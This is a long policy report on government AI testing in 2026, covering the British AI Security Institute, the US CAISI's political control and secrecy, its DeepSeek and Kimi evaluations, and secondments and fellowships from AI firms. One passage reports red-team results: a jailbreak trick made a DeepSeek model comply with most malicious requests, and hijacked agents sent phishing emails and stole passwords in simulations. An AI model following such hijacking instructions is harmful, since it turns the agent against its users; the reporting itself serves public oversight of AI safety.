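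Burnham now wants AISI to do more than test models. He asked it to publish its November letter on the day he quoted it to MPs, and he has told it to publish details of new international safety standards before the G-20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. AISI's testers are well qualified to write standards, but they will be deciding how much risk is acceptable as well as measuring it. They will then have to ask the companies covered by those standards for their next models.

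## The US testing centre: technical advice under political direction

Most frontier labs are American, so the US government can test their models without the foreign government consent that AISI turned out to need in September 2026. But the United States has spent far less than Britain on its testing centre, and during 2026 the White House tightened its control over who ran the centre and what it published.

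### From AI safety to super intelligence

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops reliable ways to measure things, and it has little power to give companies orders. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the institute test their major models before and after release.

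Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that rules made in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The staff continued to test models, but in July Trump's AI Action Plan also assigned them to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, also calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The small office therefore had to help American companies, examine their products and report on their Chinese competitors.

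By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

The centre receives $10 million a year, which the same report puts at about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also says AISI has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people. They are well qualified. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend.

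The bill that a House committee advanced in June would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a House rule allowed. It would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce's role in promoting economic growth could conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. The Department of Energy, for example, has supercomputers and long experience of national security work.

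CAISI's access to models still depends on agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

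No law obliges the companies, or anyone in government, to act on CAISI's findings, though companies sometimes have. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or it may have had too few people to find as many.

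### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI's best-known public work compares Chinese models with American ones. For its September 2025 evaluation, it tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations,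 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own staff were much less certain than his statement suggested. They wrote that they were not claiming any model was superior, on any task or in general, and that their measurements were "known to have methodological limitations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

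The open-source developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and objected, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that there was no evidence of spyware, hidden backdoors or stolen data. But a model can be unsafe without containing spyware. A business planning to let an AI agent read its email would want to know how easily a stranger could take over the agent, whoever made it. Hartford had a stronger case about the choice of target, because the administration had told CAISI to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, and the main evaluations CAISI published over the following months were all of Chinese models.

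NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. But while the two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5% on the other and DeepSeek 36.7%. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI published all these figures, so anyone could see that its summary was slightly slanted against Kimi.

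The third evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), is the most useful to a minister because it estimates how many months China is behind the frontier. It was published on 1 May and covers nine benchmarks in five fields.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, a set that CAISI assembled | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, a private CAISI test | 78% | 60% | 44% |
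| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions:

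p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. As in METR's formula, σ turns a number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties together to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities into points. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4's level was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

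Nearly all of the gap comes from the first three rows of the table. Those tests were largely or partly new to DeepSeek, whereas developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks or accidentally train it on the answers. CAISI took sensible precautions against favouring one side. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek with the company's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's scores to check that the model was working properly.

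But the eight-month estimate depends heavily on a few tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight and measured DeepSeek V4's hacking and abstract reasoning with one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks carried two-fifths of the weight. CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks on DeepSeek and estimated the overall score from them. The programming test is private, which makes it hard to cheat on but also means outsiders can't inspect it.

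Other researchers have reached both similar and very different answers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It separately found that open-weight models, which include DeepSeek's, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the US-China performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). By its measure, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March.

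These figures conflict less than they seem, because a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of progress on a test where most models already score highly. DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 in every mathematics competition but 39 points behind in hacking. A minister could reasonably treat the two as equals when choosing a cheap model for school arithmetic, but not when worried about cyber attacks.

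CAISI also compared only publicly released models, so its measure of the American frontier left out Mythos, which Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier but withheld. The gap between the best models in each country was probably greater than eight months, at least in hacking.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent on price and quality, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. The new result was unwelcome to anyone hoping to advertise American AI, and the testers reported it plainly, which is good evidence that their superiors had not dictated the results. The political direction showed in the choice of subject and in the secretary's later comments.

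### The White House response to Mythos

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when the company announced Mythos in April 2026. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

That month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Appointing a director who has just left a frontier lab raises a question about independence from industry, but the White House could have barred Burns from decisions on Anthropic's models. Removing him also warned his successors that their standing depended on the administration's feelings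 about a company. Chris Fall took over, so the centre changed leaders twice within weeks of one of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability so far.

In May officials drafted an executive order on frontier models, but Trump put off signing it because he feared it would hold back growth. He signed a smaller version on 2 June. Gizmodo reports that the order let companies volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release, while an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90. The order was also meant to strengthen defences across military and civilian networks and protect American technology from foreign rivals, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

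The order gave much of the testing work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They would also decide how capable a model had to be for the process to cover it, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work.

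The newspaper also reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. The officials were increasingly worried that people might use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI policy.

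The security argument has some merit, as it does for AISI's secrecy about its high-risk tests. But CAISI could have left out sensitive details and still published overall scores. Its DeepSeek reports, for example, contained nothing that would teach anyone to hack.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a similar argument in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) praises the NSA's expertise and accepts the need for secrecy in some areas. Budd asked for publication to resume "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and had warned American businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models. His letter suggests that concern about the halt extended beyond Trump's opponents.

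Days after the Journal's report, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration.

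The testing appears to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. This may have been reasonable, since officials must weigh security against the harm done by cutting off customers. But nobody outside government can compare their decision with what CAISI told them.

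### A framework kept from the public

Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST also became acting head of the centre. Through the summer, officials worked out how the voluntary tests would run. Tucker (2026) reported on 7 August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

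Companies that volunteer a model need to know what the testers will measure and how the results might delay a release. Everyone else has an interest in knowing too, because if the test is easy to pass, a company could advertise government approval that meant very little. Keeping individual hacking tasks secret prevents developers from training on the answers, but that doesn't obviously justify secrecy about who runs the tests, which models they cover or what happens when a model does badly.

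Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued several federal agencies for the documents at the start of September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center had used against the security commission in 2019. The commission eventually published thousands of pages. In this case, the government reached an agreement with the group that month, but Cairncross's office later wrote that it would not produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

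The September request that labs keep new models from British testers also came from Cairncross's office. That month Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check compliance, although CAISI would be an obvious body to do it.

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The move may therefore have been less of a takeover than it looked, although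 by then the White House had removed one director and halted the centre's public reports on models.

The Associated Press (AP) said on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who requested anonymity to protect staff still at the centre. Supporters of the arrangement told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the report Trump had commissioned from his science council.

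A weakness of an informal reporting line is that a request made in conversation to rewrite a finding may leave no record. If an official makes the same request to CAISI through the Commerce Department, there will probably be a memo that a court or congressional committee could later demand.

### Pressure from the government itself

An adviser free of industry influence can still tell a government what it wants to hear. CAISI depends on companies for access to their models, but the administration made the decisions that most limited its advice in 2026. Officials chose which country's models it would examine, removed its director, kept many of its findings private and gave part of its work to other agencies, none of which required falsifying a score.

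The two kinds of pressure can reinforce each other. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" makes it hard to trust with overseeing AI. A company that can persuade the president's staff to bury a finding doesn't need to influence the testers. The halt can't be explained simply as a favour to the industry, though, because not all the companies wanted a weaker CAISI. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it in the week before the Journal's report. It may have valued competent testing, or preferred a familiar voluntary tester to a regulator or the NSA.

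Political control is also partly legitimate, because voters elected Trump and not the staff of CAISI. A president is entitled to decide that the government should study Chinese models first, or that the risk of Mythos falling into criminal hands justifies secrecy. He may also ignore expert advice. But if he controls what the experts may say as well, Congress and the public cannot tell whether he ignored a warning or never received one.

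Closeness to a leader is not enough to cause this. AISI now sits in the prime minister's office, yet it still published its September finding about GPT-6 Astra. It has kept enough freedom to embarrass an American company, though a better test would be whether it published a result that embarrassed Burnham. In car safety, American officials crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. Buyers expect to see those results, so a carmaker's friends in Washington would struggle to hide a bad one.

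Congress could give CAISI some of this protection by requiring it to publish summaries on a fixed timetable and by setting a fixed term for its director. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish, but without such provisions an administration could still sideline it. More money alone would protect it even less, because an administration could still stop a larger staff from publishing its reports.

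### What secret testing says about foresight

CAISI published no forecast of Mythos that would meet the test for anticipation, and its public evaluations measured models that already existed. It had access to unreleased models under its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may have warned officials privately. Without a dated record, it isn't possible to say whether CAISI foresaw the jump.

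CAISI's public work supported one useful forecast that CAISI did not make. If Chinese developers take about eight months to match American ones, a Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos Preview was due around December 2026. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months gives a window from August 2026 to June 2027. DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download, and an export order can't switch off a downloaded model. An official who read the May evaluation could therefore have told hospitals and water companies that they had perhaps until the end of the year to patch their systems. That estimate would have been specific enough to act on, although it averages many abilities and may be wrong for hacking.

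Further evaluations of American models would have let officials and outsiders refine that date. CAISI can still do the work for officials with the right clearance. But when the results are secret, outside researchers can't point out faulty benchmarks, and the people most likely to be attacked can't use the results to prepare. Secrecy also gives testers less reason to be precise, because nobody will compare a vague warning with what happened later.

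The government could keep sensitive findings secret for a time and still preserve a record of them. CAISI could forecast how likely models are to reach particular abilities by particular dates and file the forecasts with Congress or the Commerce Department's inspector general. Officials could publish them a year later, after removing anything that would still help an attacker. CAISI estimates that Chinese developers would usually have caught up with the models by then, so hiding how capable they had been would protect little.

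## Secondments, fellowships and hires from AI companies

Collin Burns lasted four days as director of CAISI, reportedly in part because he had come from Anthropic. But a government that refused to take anyone from AI companies would struggle to find people who had worked on a frontier model. Governments bring in company staff and other outside specialists through four main arrangements.

A secondee remains employed by their home organisation, works in a government team for some months and usually goes back. A hire resigns from the company and joins the public payroll. A fellow works in a government or legislator's office while a foundation, charity or company pays the salary. A part-time reserve officer keeps a company job and advises the armed forces for a few weeks a year.

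| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What happens afterwards | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee | The employer; government may refund part | The host team | Usually returns to the employer | Staff from Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute in the UK science department |
| Former employee | Government | Government | Stays, or leaves under the usual rules on later jobs | AISI's senior scientists |
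| Fellow | A foundation, charity or company | The host office | Looks for a permanent job after a year or two | Horizon fellows in Washington |
| Reserve officer | The company, plus Army pay for time served | The Army | The company job never stopped | Detachment 201 |

In every row of the table, a public body directs the person's daily work, so conflicts of interest come mostly from who pays them now and who might employ them next.

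### Secondees in the British science department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government broke up in 2026, ran a fellowship that was in effect a secondment scheme. It offered 25 part-time places lasting 12 months, according to *DSIT opportunities*, a page from the technology trade body techUK. Employers kept paying the fellows, and DSIT reimbursed them up to the civil service rate for a similar job. DSIT told employers that fellows would return knowing how "to feed into policy work with impact".

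One of the 2025 placements, on "Emerging Technologies & Tech Surprise" in the Government Office for Science, was close to the job of anticipating capability jumps. Another was in a team that described itself as championing the technology sector's interests inside and outside government, so a secondee from a technology company would feel little conflict of loyalty there.

The best-documented individual cases, which came about separately, both involve Faculty, the AI company that Marc Warner ran while he sat on the AI Council. openDemocracy (2026) found that Faculty sent a mid-level employee to DSIT for four months from October 2024. Earlier that year, Faculty had lent someone to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Labour valued this help at £36,000, or roughly £4,000 a day, which is probably closer to what Faculty charges clients than to what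 it paid the employee.

After Labour took office, Faculty won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from the education and housing ministries. No evidence links the DSIT secondee to either contract, but the government refused to tell openDemocracy what the secondee had worked on.

In November 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to work in DSIT for 11 months. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reports that Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan. If his account is right, he helped shape the text after the plan's named author, Matt Clifford, had ended his formal appointment as its reviewer in September 2024. The institute replied that the secondment was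 public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time. A government spokesperson said ministers made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise.

Neither Faculty nor the institute builds frontier models, so their staff could not have brought much inside knowledge of upcoming ones. The closest British case involving a frontier lab is a project with Anthropic to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic said that its engineers would work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service so that the government could eventually maintain the system itself. Anthropic does not call them secondees, and they are more like a supplier's engineers working on a client's premises. They can explain how Claude behaves, but they are the wrong people to advise civil servants on whether to buy a rival's model.

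Google DeepMind made a broader offer in December 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company said it might lend engineering expertise to government departments and agreed to exchange technical information with AISI, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". Ministers could get an earlier warning this way than from any secondee, because the information would come from inside the company as developments happened. But the agreement is voluntary, and the company decides what to pass on.

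The public can't tell how common secondments from AI companies are. In January 2026 an MP asked which organisations had seconded staff into central government since July 2024. The Cabinet Office (2026) held at least some of the names but refused to publish them, arguing that with so few records, people could identify the individuals. That worry is fair for a junior employee, but the Cabinet Office could have published the number of secondees from each industry instead. Ministers had been more open about Downing Street, telling an MP that no outside organisation had seconded anyone there since the 2024 election (Cabinet Office, *10 Downing Street*, 2025).

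### What AISI can pay

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who has served as its chief technology officer, are former lab employees. Because they no longer answer to a company, hiring them raises fewer conflicts of interest than secondment would. Hiring is harder, though, because the government has to compete with the labs on pay.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for researchers, lists five pay levels, from £65,000–£75,000 to £145,000. The top level combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, so almost half the pay is a supplement for scarce skills. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level.

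AISI's pay is generous for the civil service, but a $2 million package, at the low end of what many of the staff turned down, would be about ten times its top salary. The comparison is rough because lab packages often include shares that may lose value or take years to pay out, but no plausible rise in public pay would close the gap.

AISI therefore attracts researchers through the work itself, offering early access to several companies' models and freedom from "product pressure". OpenAI employees do not normally get to examine Anthropic's next model before release, so this access is worth a good deal of money to some researchers. In a New York Times article that The Star republished, some staff called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to work at a lab afterwards has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after selling any shares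 in it.

Inside knowledge also goes out of date. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is about sixfold growth in a year. Someone who left a lab a year ago therefore knew much weaker systems than the lab has today. An understanding of how labs train and test models lasts longer, and it helps a government team notice when a company has avoided a question.

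### Horizon and the fellows in Congress

Congress has a worse shortage of technical staff than the British government. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. Travis Moore, a former House aide, recalled that about a decade before ChatGPT he was trying to work out his boss's position on a cyber security bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a large technology company, and having to do so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, which pays for technologists to work in congressional offices and no longer takes corporate money.

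The Horizon Institute for Public Service does similar work, focusing on AI and biotechnology. It gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and funds them for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying much more would attract people who would not stay on for a government salary.

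Zwetsloot's approach seems to have worked. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page making the case for donations, reports that every fellow who had finished by the time the page was written had stayed in policy or public service. The Horizon Fellowship was still recruiting in August 2026, for jobs starting in 2027.

The argument over Horizon is about its funding. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which traced the fellows' salaries to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need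 a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. One of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that the foundation's network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies, because few others could afford to comply. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, called for "full disclosure" of where fellows came from.

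Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. But in August 2022, while it was still incubating the programme, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. In the same document, it wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a particular worldview.

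The claim that Horizon served the AI companies is weaker than the claim that it reflected its funder's priorities. The companies disagreed on licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticized fellows for working on policy that mattered to effective altruists, many of whom support controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Those controls reduced American chipmakers' sales, so a foundation with too much influence over Congress is not necessarily acting for the industry.

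The foundation's concerns have also held up better than its critics expected. One critic, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". By the end of 2026, ministers routinely discussed automated hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. That doesn't answer Raji's point about attention, since a Senate office with one AI specialist can still neglect biased hiring software while preparing for more severe risks.

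The companies' funding was more visible in another programme, through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, published in Politico that December, Bordelon (2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, came up with the idea and pitched it to the society's head over dinner in July. The fellows were at work by October.

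The society said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, was unpersuaded, saying that people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie argued that making good policy on a cutting-edge technology requires talking to the people building it. Both are right, but a senator can consult those people without letting their employers pay the staff who assess their advice.

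Fellowships do little to build lasting expertise. Two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but offices had no money for the jobs, so just under a third could. Congress then has to train new fellows and look for someone to fund them.

Britain has begun to use company money in a similar way. Meta is paying $1 million for AI fellows to work on public services and national security through the Alan Turing Institute, according to *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026). Dunton names five fellows, of whom four are university academics and one is a data scientist at the institute. Their job is to build open-source tools, which gives Meta less influence over policy than paying for a minister's AI adviser would.

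### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve, a rank that usually takes a career officer more than ten years to reach. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, would give senior leaders part-time advice on "targeted projects", according to the US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

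The Army appointed them before deciding what they would work on. Its spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management". When Defense One (2025) asked an Army official about their projects the next month, the official replied, "There isn't an answer yet".

Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and can do it remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. This part-time arrangement appeals to both sides because the Army gets advice from people it couldn't afford to employ, and they keep their salaries and shares. The Army has also cut the time it takes to bring in specialists as officers from over 18 months to about six months.

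In June 2026 the Army commissioned three more members, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four with influencing the Army's analysis of munitions supplies, investment in its own arms plants and depots, and early strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. It does not mention forecasting what AI models will be able to do. Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer when he joined, so he presumably knew what the company planned to release, but there is no public record of his sharing this with the Army.

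Sankar has the clearest conflict of interest. He reportedly holds Palantir shares and options worth more than $200 million, and the company has an $823 million Army contract. The Army says that members must disclose their finances, take yearly ethics training and stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests. It also says that lawyers review each assignment. Military.com reported in 2025 that the first four members would not have to step back from all of the department's business dealings. Both can be true, because general advice need not concern a particular contract. For example, if Sankar persuaded generals to rely more on commercial software, Palantir could benefit even if he never discussed the company. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a campaign group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break conflict-of-interest law.

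### Conflict rules and Ian Hogarth's shares

Governments have four main ways to handle such conflicts. Disclosure lets colleagues or the public take an adviser's interest into account. Recusal keeps the adviser out of decisions that affect that interest. Divestment removes the interest, and a waiting period delays a move to a job where the adviser could exploit what they learned in office.

Ian Hogarth's appointment as AISI's chair shows how strict divestment can be. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, officials decided that four of his investments fell directly within the new body's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, and the smaller AI firms Conjecture and Lakera. He disposed of his shares in all but Stability AI, and arranged not to gain personally from his Stability AI shares. He also gave up his stake in Faculty, although officials had not required it.

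Unusually, Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value at the time of sale. Otherwise he could have profited from events after his appointment, including decisions he had influenced, and would have had a reason to delay selling while Anthropic's value rose.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026, investors might soon value it at $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early investor's gain would have been smaller because the company issued new shares along the way. Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice but the right one.

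He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, so divestment did not remove all his conflicts of interest. He had to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies within AISI's scope, avoid government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a stake, and keep what he learned as chair from his outside interests.

Divestment works well for investors, but a secondee's main interest is a job, which they can't sell. Recusal also works poorly for someone advising on AI policy in general, since almost every decision may affect their employer. When Clifford planned to keep his public post after joining Anthropic, a committee chair asked whether some conflicts were too large for recusal. Disclosure is therefore the main protection with many secondees, but it doesn't help the public if the government won't name their employers.

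Secondment can also weaken waiting periods. Laura Gilbert, a senior civil servant who had led a government AI team, left for an outside job, then returned to help move the team into DSIT. Four months later she left again to become head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the institute had hired her before sending her back, and called this a potential loophole in the rules against lobbying former colleagues. Gilbert described her return as a secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, which Oracle's Larry Ellison founded, and said its purpose was a smooth handover. That is useful, but her return makes it harder to say when her waiting period should have begun.

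The rules also focus more on favours to one company than on help for a whole industry. When the appointments watchdog considered Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic, it noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company, "as opposed to sector wide". That distinction makes more sense in retail or farming, where thousands of businesses share the benefit of a sector-wide decision, than in frontier AI, where only a handful do. A decision about how to regulate all frontier AI companies could be worth far more to Anthropic than a government contract.

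### Whether insiders bring earlier warnings

The case for accepting these conflicts is that insiders know what is coming. There is little public evidence for this. AISI already employed people from the labs when Hogarth gave his early warning about AI agents, but he also had AISI's own results, and it is impossible to tell how much the former lab staff contributed.

The claim that insiders give ministers more notice is plausible but untested. Nobody has published a comparison of forecasts by government teams with and without people from AI companies. A department could make one without much difficulty by asking both groups for the probability that a model will pass a given test by a given date, then scoring the answers. Even the heads of the labs were surprised by the pace of progress in 2023, so a mid-level employee on loan may not see much further ahead.

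The opposite claim, that insiders narrow the options ministers consider, has not been properly tested either. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group told openDemocracy that ministers would not get a strategy built on British open-source software by asking the Tony Blair and Ellison institutes to help write policy. The suspicion is reasonable, but ministers had chosen a plan for growth before Westgarth arrived, and may have wanted his help because he agreed with it. Proving that he narrowed the options would require earlier drafts with options that were later cut, and a record of who cut them.

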